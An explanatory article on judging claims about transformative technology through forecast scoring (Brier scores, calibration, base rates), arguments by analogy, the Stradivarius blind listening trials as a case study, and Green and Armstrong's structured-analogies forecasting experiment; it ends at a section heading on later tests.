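# Forecasting track records and historical analogies as evidence about transformative technology

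## How forecasts are scored and what an analogy can prove

Claims that a technology will transform the world are hard to test in advance, so people commonly judge them using two kinds of evidence from the past. A track record shows how often earlier forecasts, on similar subjects or from the same people, came true. In a historical analogy, people draw a conclusion about the present case from what happened in an older one that looks similar. Writers have used both to argue about nuclear energy, solar power, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), often reaching opposite conclusions.

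A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Claims about such technologies are usually long-range forecasts, meaning forecasts for ten or more years ahead.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is fully checkable if it has a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. Many old technology forecasts lack at least one of these, which is a large part of why they are hard to score. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives precise and vague examples. One forecaster predicted in 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which can be checked against the actual figure. Another expected in 1964 that "reliable" weather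 forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but scoring that prediction requires first deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

A short, plain question can have several meanings. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean that the self-driving taxi company issues a press release, obtains a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

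The forecasting website Metaculus asks its question writers to name a data source, say what happens if that source stops publishing, and settle borderline cases beforehand. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* also include a "Clairvoyance Test", which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who had seen the future could say definitely whether its criterion had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, so the guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050. The narrower question can be answered definitely, but the answer is not quite what the writer wanted to know. Even with these precautions, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting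 Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

A count of correct forecasts means little without the probabilities the forecaster gave. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done badly if she claimed 90% confidence and well if she claimed 50%.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities can be good at two things, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely their probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

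The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 50 events, and 40 of them happen. Each event that happened adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each that didn't adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64 = 8, and dividing by 50 gives a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, whatever happened.

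The forecasts in this example are perfectly calibrated but show no discrimination, since every event got the same number. Anyone who already knew that four fifths of such events happen could have matched the score without studying any of them. A more discriminating forecaster would have identified in advance some of the events that didn't happen. The table compares four ways of forecasting the same 50 events.

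| Probabilities stated | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 100% for every event | 0.20 |
| 80% for every event | 0.16 |
| 95% for 40 events, of which 38 happen; 20% for the other 10, of which 2 happen | 0.07 |

Statisticians can split the score into parts. In Kolassa's version, from *The Brier score and its decomposition*, the score equals a calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. (Kolassa calls these reliability, resolution and uncertainty; this "resolution" is unrelated to resolution criteria.) For the last row of the table, the sum is 0 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.07. Kolassa's own example has 64 forecasts and a score of 0.199, made up of 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249. That forecaster gave eight events a 0% chance and two of them happened, yet the calibration error adds only 0.012 to the score. Most of the score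 reflects the forecasts' failure to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't.

Squaring the gap encourages forecasters to report what they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because weather forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system their superiors used. He wanted a score that nobody could improve by misstating their opinion. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. If she believes the probability is 80%, she can expect a score of 0.16 if she says so, 0.20 if she says 100%, and 0.25 if she says 50%. An average of the unsquared gaps would be lowest at 100%, so she could expect a better score by exaggerating.

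### Baselines and small samples

A Brier score means little on its own, because some events are easier to forecast than others. Muehlhauser notes that a person can achieve excellent calibration by repeatedly forecasting a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads. Scorers therefore compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues".

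One common baseline is to give the same probability every time, equal to the rate at which such events usually happen. Brier illustrated this with ten forecasts of the chance of rain, three of which were followed by rain. The forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (His formula counts both rain and no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.) Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the choice of baseline. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in yes, so a person who answered 30% to all of them would score 0.21. That person would beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, without knowing anything about the individual questions.

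Luck also affects track records, and twenty forecasts are too few to reliably distinguish a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes twenty forecasts at 80%, 16 will come true on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. That forecaster will often get 14 or 18 hits, and will get 13 or fewer about 9% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" events happen only 65% of the time will get 16 or more about 12% of the time.

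More questions help, but slowly. Over 100 questions, events that happen 70% of the time produce on average ten more hits than events that happen 60% of the time, a difference of roughly two standard deviations. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a veteran of a large forecasting tournament, gives a similar rule of thumb that it takes on the order of 100 different questions to identify consistently good forecasters. This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent. If thirty forecasts about electric cars all depend on the price of batteries, they are closer to one observation than to thirty.

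### Feasibility, timing and effect

A technology forecast usually makes several claims at once. The Union of International Associations describes technology forecasting as predicting the timing, character and extent of change. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), by a committee of the US National Research Council, widened an older definition to include the rate of diffusion, meaning how fast people take a technology up. When judging an old forecast, it helps to ask separately whether the technology was feasible, whether it arrived when predicted, and whether it had the predicted effect.

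A forecast can be right about whether a technology is feasible but wrong about when it will arrive or what effect it will have. A forecaster who said in 1964 that most homes would have a video telephone by 1980 was right that engineers could build one, but decades too early about the date. One who said in the early 1960s that supersonic airliners would carry passengers within fifteen years was right about feasibility and timing, since Concorde entered service in 1976, but would have been wrong about the effect if he had also predicted that they would replace ordinary jets on long routes.

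When someone cites a failed forecast as a warning, it matters which part of the forecast failed. A missed date is evidence about timing. Whether it is also evidence against feasibility depends on why the date slipped. High prices or a hostile regulator are much weaker evidence against feasibility than a law of physics is. Yet scorers normally mark a dated forecast as simply true or false, so a technology that arrives two years late gets the same score as one that is impossible. Claims that a technology will be transformative depend most on its predicted effect, which is also the part of a forecast that is hardest to write a resolution criterion for.

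### An analogy as an argument

Unlike a track record, which concerns forecasts, an analogy concerns the events themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* summarizes this kind of argument in three steps: two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and therefore the second has that feature too, or something similar. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and the support for it ranges from strong to negligible.

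An analogy about technology is worth writing out in four parts: the source case, which is the past case someone cites; the target claim, which is the present claim they use it to judge; the features the two share; and the reason those features should produce the same outcome. One of the encyclopedia's examples has all four. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure like morphine's and made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain. Morphine was the source case, and the target claim was that meperidine is a painkiller. The shared features were the similar structure and the unusual tail reaction. The reason to expect the same outcome was that these features suggested the two drugs act on the body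 in the same way. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed his guess.

The easiest part of an analogy to leave out is the reason the similarities support the conclusion, and a long list of similarities cannot replace it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. None of these similarities shows what life requires. More similarity can even weaken an argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold works against life, so the analogy supports the case for life on early Mars better than the case for life there now.

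The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two tests that the philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed for arguments by analogy. The source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and the target must have no known difference that would break that connection. The philosopher Mary Hesse also required the connection to be causal, which seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction, only that they went together, and he called for an experiment. A strong correlation can therefore stand in for a known cause, but nobody can establish a correlation from one historical episode.

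An analogy that passes both tests may still prove only that the target claim deserves investigation. Bartha, who defends analogy, argues for no more than this, and giving the claim a probability is a further step.

### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for that step, and it is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give the rule in this form:

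posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Orloff and Bloom's first example is a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50, but the odds of disease rise only to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, because the disease is so rare.

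Suppose, using invented percentages, that someone gives a new technology a 10% chance of transforming the economy, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that its cost has halved in five years. If 60% of technologies that transform the economy show such a fall in cost, and 20% of the others do, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, a 25% chance. Suppose instead the news is that experts have ridiculed the idea. If experts ridicule bold claims about equally often whether the claims are right or wrong, the odds stay at about 1 to 9.

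One can multiply the likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent both when the claim is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Three failed forecasts that rest on the same mistaken assumption are not independent. Analogies raise another difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. Everyone in the debate usually knows the source case already, so treating it as new evidence would count it twice. One answer is that an analogy helps set the prior odds.

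### Base rates and reference classes

The more familiar way to set prior odds is to count. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case, and the base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. The trouble is that every event belongs to many classes. Imagine that a firm promises to sell a household robot within five years, and that the records (again invented) look like this:

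| Reference class | Arrived on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products announced with a date | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Household robots announced with a date | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Products announced by this firm | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The robot belongs to all three classes, and the records alone do not show which one should count. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. They therefore cannot solve it for a claim about one transformative technology.

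A narrower reference class contains cases more similar to the new one, but fewer of them, so chance affects the base rate more. Technologies that changed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution form a very small class under any definition. An analogy to a single past event amounts to a reference class with one member, unless there is a reason that links the shared features to the outcome.

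It also matters who chose that member. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people remember, choose or publish only some cases or forecasts. Advocates of an analogy stress the similarities, critics stress the differences, and both can usually find a past case to suit them. Suppose history offers twenty technologies roughly like the new one, ten that transformed an industry and ten that disappointed. An enthusiast can cite a success and a sceptic can cite a failure whether or not the new technology will work, so being able to cite one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same problem affects any hand-picked case, including Stradivarius violins, and any forecaster who advertises ten correct predictions without mentioning the ninety others. The best protection is to fix the rule for choosing cases before looking at their outcomes.

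## Stradivarius violins and the claim that science could not match them

Antonio Stradivari (1644–1737) made violins in Cremona, Italy. Most celebrated soloists since the early 1800s have played instruments by him or by Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" (1698–1744), who also worked there, and many musicians believe that nobody has made violins as good since. Writers on science have used this belief as an example of something modern methods cannot do, though they differ on what the example proves. The usual claim, that modern science cannot reproduce what Stradivari made, has two parts. The first is that his violins are better than the best new ones, and the second is that nobody today knows how to make new ones as good. People argued about the second part for more than a century before anyone published a well-controlled test of the first part with violinists as judges.

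### Polanyi's argument from lost skill

The best-known version of this claim comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he called it pathetic that researchers with microscopes, chemistry, mathematics and electronics were still struggling to reproduce a single violin of the kind that the barely literate Stradivari had made routinely two centuries earlier.

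Polanyi saw this as evidence of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. *An Example of the Good Life*, an essay in the London Review of Books, gives the examples of riding a bicycle and picking out a familiar face in a crowd, which people can do without being able to explain how. In passages reproduced in the blog post *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), Polanyi argues that skilled people follow rules they do not know as rules, and that written maxims help only someone who already has the practical knowledge. If so, people learn a craft mainly by example, and the craft dies when its practitioners stop training apprentices. Studying the finished objects may not revive it.

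Cattani, Dunbar and Shapira (2012) give the history behind this argument in *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss*. The Cremonese makers treated their methods as trade secrets and taught them through daily work with apprentices. Violin making in Cremona had largely stopped by 1750. Makers elsewhere were then producing plenty of instruments for the average player, and a better tone did not bring a higher price. Demand for the powerful Cremonese sound grew in the 19th century, as concerts moved into public halls, but by then the masters and their apprentices were dead. The French maker Jean-Baptiste Vuillaume spent his career copying their violins. The Italian restorer Simone Sacconi repaired about 350 of Stradivari's instruments, studied his moulds and notes, and concluded that there were no secrets. Cattani and colleagues still regard these revivals as unsuccessful, because neither man had worked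 beside the masters. Their evidence that the copies fell short is mainly the opinion of performers, which the blind trials later called into question.

Polanyi's general idea has influenced debates about machines more than his violin example has. In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of programming a computer to do things that people do without knowing the rules. How serious that difficulty is depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the physics of riding a bicycle can be written down in full, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), a paper on large language models, disagrees, arguing that no number of separate if-then rules can capture quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. Even if that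 is right, it rules out only machines built from written rules, and a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to write them.

### Announcements that someone had found the secret

Scientists have proposed many physical explanations for the Stradivarius sound. A 2003 paper suggested that Europe's unusually cold climate between 1645 and 1715 slowed tree growth, giving Stradivari wood with dense growth rings. Stoel and Borman (2008), in *A Comparison of Wood Density between Classical Cremonese and Modern Violins*, used a medical scanning technique to compare five old violins with eight modern ones. They found no significant difference in median density, which counts against the idea that the old wood was simply denser. But density varied less between the early and late growth in each ring in the old violins, so the wood remained a possible explanation.

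Varnish is an older proposed explanation for the violins' sound. The violin dealers W. H., A. F. and A. E. Hill wrote in 1902 that varnish makes or mars a well-built instrument. But Cattani and colleagues note that ultraviolet photographs show modern varnish on most Stradivari and Guarneri violins, so the original coat cannot explain how those violins sound today.

The biochemist Joseph Nagyvary attracted the most attention. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of the Stradivarius*, he caused a stir among violin makers in 1977 by suggesting that chemistry mattered at least as much as craftsmanship. His team's 2006 paper in *Nature* concluded only that the masters' wood could have been chemically treated. A 2009 press report, *Secrets Of Stradivarius' unique violin sound revealed, prof says*, described his theory as having "definitive experimental support" after 33 years of work. But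 the minerals in the wood could have come from other sources, since loggers floated timber down from the mountains and some of Stradivari's logs may have lain in seawater.

The search continued. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri*, published in 2021, found little consensus after two centuries of investigation, and *Infrared microscopy plays first fiddle to solve a violin mystery* reports on a further attempt. Some of the chemical findings may well be correct, but to explain a superior sound, a researcher also has to show that the treatment changed the sound and that listeners or players prefer the result. Most of the announcements simply assumed that the sound was superior.

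### The blind trials

Claudia Fritz, a French researcher in musical acoustics, and Joseph Curtin, an American violin maker, tested that assumption with colleagues. Their paper, *Preferences among old and new violins*, describes an experiment with 21 experienced violinists at a competition in Indianapolis in September 2010. The team used three new violins and three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. The old violins together were worth about $10 million, roughly 100 times as much as the new ones.

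The violinists played in a dimly lit hotel room, wearing modified welders' goggles. The researchers dabbed scent under each chinrest to mask any distinctive smell. The test was double-blind, since the researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles and did not know which was which.

In the first part, each violinist compared ten pairs of violins, playing each instrument for one minute. Nine pairs were different, and the tenth was a repeat to test consistency. Every pair contained an old and a new violin, but the players did not know this. On average they chose the old violin in 3.7 of the nine different pairs, compared with the 4.5 expected if they had no preference. The 95% confidence interval, 2.8 to 4.5, only just included that figure. Most of the gap came from one unpopular Stradivari, made in about 1700, and the other five violins did about equally well. Only 11 of the 21 players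 made the same choice both times they played the repeated pair, so these one-minute judgements may not have been very reliable.

In the second part, the players had twenty minutes with all six violins and chose one to take home. Thirteen chose a new violin and eight an old one. One new violin got eight votes, and the unpopular Stradivari got one. When the researchers asked what kind of violin they had chosen, three players guessed correctly whether it was old or new, seven guessed wrongly and seven said they had no idea. The guesses are weak evidence on their own, because each player guessed only about a favourite, and anyone who believes that old violins are better has a reason to think a favourite is old. National Geographic's *Violinists can't tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012) reproduced a comment by one participant, John Soloninka, who wrote that he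 had expected to hear the difference and could not.

The results annoyed many soloists. One of them, Hugues Borsarello, called Fritz and offered to help design a better experiment, as Curtin recounts in Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*. The researchers ran it near Paris in September 2012 and published the results in 2014 as *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*. Five of the six old violins were by Stradivari. Ten well-known soloists, seven of whom normally played old Italian instruments, had to choose a violin to replace their own on an imaginary concert tour. Each had 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and another 75 in a 300-seat concert hall, and could compare the test violins with their own, play with a pianist and ask a trusted listener for advice.

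Six of the ten soloists chose a new violin. This result is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for old violins. If four in five soloists would choose an old violin under these conditions, four or fewer in a group of ten would do so less than 1% of the time. The result does not show that new violins are better, however, since ten tosses of a fair coin produce at least six heads about 38% of the time.

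The soloists also guessed the ages of violins, which was a better test than asking only about favourites. Of 69 guesses, 33 were right, 31 were wrong and five were too vague to count. If the 64 clear guesses were independent, the result is consistent with a true success rate between about 39% and 64%. The soloists may have had a slight ability to tell old violins from new ones, but they lacked the reliable ability that many musicians assumed.

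*Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) reports two further experiments, which tested listeners. Each compared three new violins with three Stradivaris, the first in the Paris hall and the second in 2013 in an 860-seat hall in New York. Soloists played the same short passage on both violins of a pair, behind a screen that let the sound through. In both cities listeners marked on a scale which violin projected better, meaning it could be heard better at a distance. The New York listeners also marked which they preferred. The Paris experiment tested projection with and without an orchestra, and the results were nearly identical.

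| Trial | Judges | Old and new violins | Result | Guesses about age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis, 2010 | 21 violinists | 3 and 3 | 13 chose a new violin, 8 an old one | 3 right, 7 wrong, 7 "no idea" |
| Paris, 2012 | 10 soloists | 6 and 6 | 6 chose a new violin, 4 an old one | 33 right, 31 wrong, 5 unclear |
| Paris, 2012 | 55 listeners | 3 and 3 | New violins projected better, by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 122 of 273 right |
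| New York, 2013 | 82 listeners | 3 and 3 | New violins projected better and listeners preferred them, both by 0.27 | Not part of the test |

When an audience in Paris guessed whether violins were old or new, seven soloists played their own instruments, to rule out unfamiliarity as an explanation for the results. About 84% of the audience mistook the first violin, an old one, for new, and about 76% mistook the second, a new one, for old.

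### The dispute over the trials

Critics first objected to the room in which the violins were tested. National Geographic quoted one distinguished violinist as saying, "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot." Curtin and Fritz replied in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins* that violinists like to try instruments in a room without much echo, and that touring soloists often play in hotel rooms. Their reply did not address an objection from the cellist Steven Isserlis and other players, that a Stradivarius may sound quiet to the player and still carry to the back of a hall. The concert-hall experiments tested this claim. All three new violins outprojected the three Stradivaris overall in Paris, and the violin that sounded loudest to the players also projected best. Fritz and colleagues found no instrument that sounded quiet to the player but projected better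 than louder ones.

Some players say it takes years to get the best out of a Stradivarius. Curtin and Fritz answered that the same might be true of a new violin, and that players looking for an instrument often reject one after a few minutes. They also suggested that players may work longer at an old violin because they expect more from it. The Paris soloists had two and a half hours instead of one, but no trial lasted long enough to settle this objection.

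Critics also argued that the old violins were poor examples or badly adjusted. In Indianapolis the owners did not let the researchers change anything, even the strings. Curtin and Fritz took this to mean that the owners were satisfied, but that is weaker assurance of good adjustment than having an expert do the work. In Paris experts adjusted the old violins, and a dealer looked after them throughout.

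The choice of instruments remains a limitation, because the trials used at most nine different Stradivari violins out of the several hundred that survive. The narrow error margins in the listener studies reflect only uncertainty about listeners, so a different set of violins could have given a different result. For the Paris trial, the team also selected the new violins more strictly, choosing six of 15, compared with six of nine old ones. That would be unfair in a comparison of typical violins, but is more reasonable for testing whether any modern maker can match Stradivari. A defender of the old violins can still say that the best ones were absent, though Curtin and Fritz asked how anyone would identify those except by another blind test.

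*Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014), on Violinist.com, objected that the soloists' age guesses came from a "30-second guessing game". A slower test might reveal a difference, but a quick test is fair for the claim, made in a 1994 paper on violin acoustics, that any musician could tell immediately whether an instrument was antique or modern.

*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* objects that live tests make listeners remember one violin while hearing the next, and do not match the loudness of the two. It cites blind tests that favoured Stradivari, in which listeners could switch freely between recordings of the violins. Matching the loudness would defeat the purpose of a projection test, since loudness is part of what makes a violin carry. The New York preferences are more vulnerable to the loudness objection, because listeners may have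 liked the new violins partly for being louder. Only 158 of the 548 explanations they gave for their choices mentioned projection, but people do not always know why they prefer a sound.

Curtin makes violins for a living and another member of the team worked for a string manufacturer, so both may have had a commercial interest. But National Geographic reported that three of the seven people who ran the Paris trial owned and played old Italian instruments.

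The trials make it unlikely that Stradivari violins are generally far superior. They provide much less evidence about small differences, exceptional violins, or what a player discovers after a year with an instrument.

### What the modern makers achieved

Fritz and colleagues leave open whether recent makers have closed a gap or it was never as wide as people thought. The trials don't show which is true, since nobody ran the same experiment in Polanyi's day. If the gap was real in 1958, Polanyi was right about the violins of his time but wrong to suggest that the loss was permanent. If there was no gap, makers had not failed in the way he was trying to explain.

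The modern makers did not learn from anyone who had worked with Stradivari, but they were skilled craftspeople with tacit knowledge gained from other teachers and from practice. Polanyi's general view of skill can therefore still hold without his example. No machine replaced a violin maker in these trials, so they are not evidence that anyone has automated the craft. The trials also compared new violins with old ones as they are now. Most old violins have been extensively modified to keep them playable, so even a new violin that matched one perfectly would not match what left Stradivari's workshop.

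The results did not end the demand for old violins either. *Infrared microscopy plays first fiddle to solve a violin mystery* mentions an 18th-century Stradivarius that sold, years after the first trials, for $15 million. One of the Indianapolis players, who later won a prize at the competition, chose a new violin without knowing it was new. When asked what kind of violin it was, he said he hoped it was an old Italian.

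### Which claims the case can support

People may cite the violins for at least four different lessons, and each applies to a different kind of claim about a new technology.

Stradivarius violins are a useful counterexample to the claim that outsiders can never match a skill because its practitioners cannot write it down. The original makers died without leaving full instructions, and other people later made instruments that experts could not reliably tell apart from theirs. This weakens an argument for "never", but it is little evidence of when a machine will acquire a given skill. Permanent loss may also be unusual. *Technically Lost*, an essay on the history of technology, discusses the view that very few technologies have flourished, disappeared and never been equalled since. Anyone who started from that view would have doubted the Stradivarius story even before the first blind trial.

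The reputation of Stradivarius violins did not hold up in blind tests, which matters for claims that rest on experts' sense of quality. This is a reason to ask for a blind test before accepting, for example, that audiences will always recognise and prefer music by human composers, though it is not evidence of how that test would turn out. The same caution applies to an impressive demonstration by a company the audience already admires. Fritz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a wine more pleasant when they were told it cost more.

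The announcements about wood and chemicals are relevant to claims that a discovery has just removed the last obstacle to a technology. A researcher who has worked on one explanation for 33 years is likely to sound confident whether or not it is correct, so their confidence is weak evidence for it. But premature announcements do not show that progress is impossible. Makers produced violins that did well in the trials while scientists still disagreed about the "secret".

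Besides good sound, many buyers of a Stradivarius want its history, beauty and rarity, which a new violin cannot offer. A forecaster who assumes that buyers will switch once a cheaper product performs as well as an expensive one may therefore misjudge a technology's economic effect. The same caution applies to art, antiques and perhaps some personal services. It applies much less to electricity, since few customers care which power station it came from.

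### How much one hand-picked case is worth

Before 2012, a sceptic could cite the violins as evidence of a skill that science had failed to match. Since then, an optimist has been able to cite them as a supposed barrier that fell. A case that an advocate searched for is weaker evidence than one chosen at random, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

Suppose we want to test the claim that machines will soon match the best human practitioners of some craft. A past case "fits" this claim if people once called a skill unmatchable and others later matched it. Suppose also that a case chosen at random fits with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false (these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, so someone who starts at even odds (50%) should move to odds of 2.5 to 1 (about 71%).

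Suppose the advocate looked through ten such cases and mentioned only one that fits. The audience then learns only that at least one of the ten fits. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.893, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1, and a 50% probability rises only to about 53%. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent given whether the claim is true.

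| Cases searched for one that fits | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 53% |

The audience rarely knows how many cases an advocate considered, and the advocate may not know either. People remember striking examples more easily than dull ones, so much of the selection can happen before anyone consciously picks a case. The same discount applies to any other single precedent chosen for its outcome, including nuclear energy.

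Reporting all ten cases would restore their value as evidence, because an advocate's single good example could come from a set in which five cases fit or one in which only two do. With five, the likelihood ratio would be about 9.3, raising a 50% probability to 90%, while with two it would be about 0.15, lowering the probability to 13%.

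## Tests of forecasting by analogy, and the analogies offered for AI

People who forecast by analogy often stop at the first past case that supports what they already think. US officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relied on Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most comparable site, and examined no others. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

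In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) use this example to argue that forecasting by analogy needs a procedure. They had searched for evidence that analogies improve forecasts and found very little, so they designed a method and tested it on real conflicts. They later published the same main results in a journal under the same title (Green and Armstrong, 2007).

### How the procedure works

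An administrator first writes a short description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes, with advice from experts who are neutral or have opposing biases. The administrator then recruits other experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases. Each of them describes as many such cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.

Next, for each case, the expert notes the similarities and differences, scores the similarity from 0 (none) to 10 (high), and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened. The administrator, not the expert, then derives a forecast using a rule fixed in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case with the highest score.

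For example, one expert considered a hostile bid for a telephone company and recalled a bank takeover (scored 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover, which scored highest, matched the option in which the bid succeeds at about the original price, so that option became the forecast. The method uses a rule because experts may know useful facts but combine them badly.

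### What the experiment found

The experts predicted the outcomes of eight conflicts, choosing from three to six options for each. Green and Armstrong disguised conflicts that people might recognise, and threw out the responses of experts who recognised one anyway. They compared the structured forecasts with those of experts who used only their judgement. The table gives the share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

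| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists' sit-in over government support | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Athletes' demand for 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Manufacturer's decision about new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
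| Unusual retail deal offered to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average across conflicts | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise in favour of analogies about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 9% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the dam dispute, without which the averages are 39% and 29%.

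Experts who recalled two or more cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who recalled only one. Forecasts were also more accurate when the expert, or someone close to the expert, had direct experience of the recalled case (49% against 37%). Experts with both advantages were right 60% of the time, but they made only 23 forecasts, so that figure could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

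Experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarises a companion study of unaided judgement, in which experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt most sure about and 41% of those they felt less sure about.

The rule also did slightly better than the experts who supplied the analogies. After filling in the form, they made their own predictions, and 42% were correct. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted his or her own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

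The experiment has several weaknesses. Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. The structured form took more work, so the people who completed it may have been keener or better informed. Experts who recalled several cases may also have forecast better because they knew more, rather than because they recalled the cases. However, 44 of the "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had tried to think of analogies and failed. These were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so counting them as unaided did not make the new method look better.

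Role play, in which people act out the parties to a conflict, did better than either method. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 62% accuracy for this technique, called simulated interaction, against 45% for structured analogies. Role play imitates the process that produces the outcome, so the result is modest evidence that modeling the mechanism can produce better forecasts than searching for similar cases. But this approach works only when someone can build a reasonable imitation of the process.

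### A later test and a disputed use

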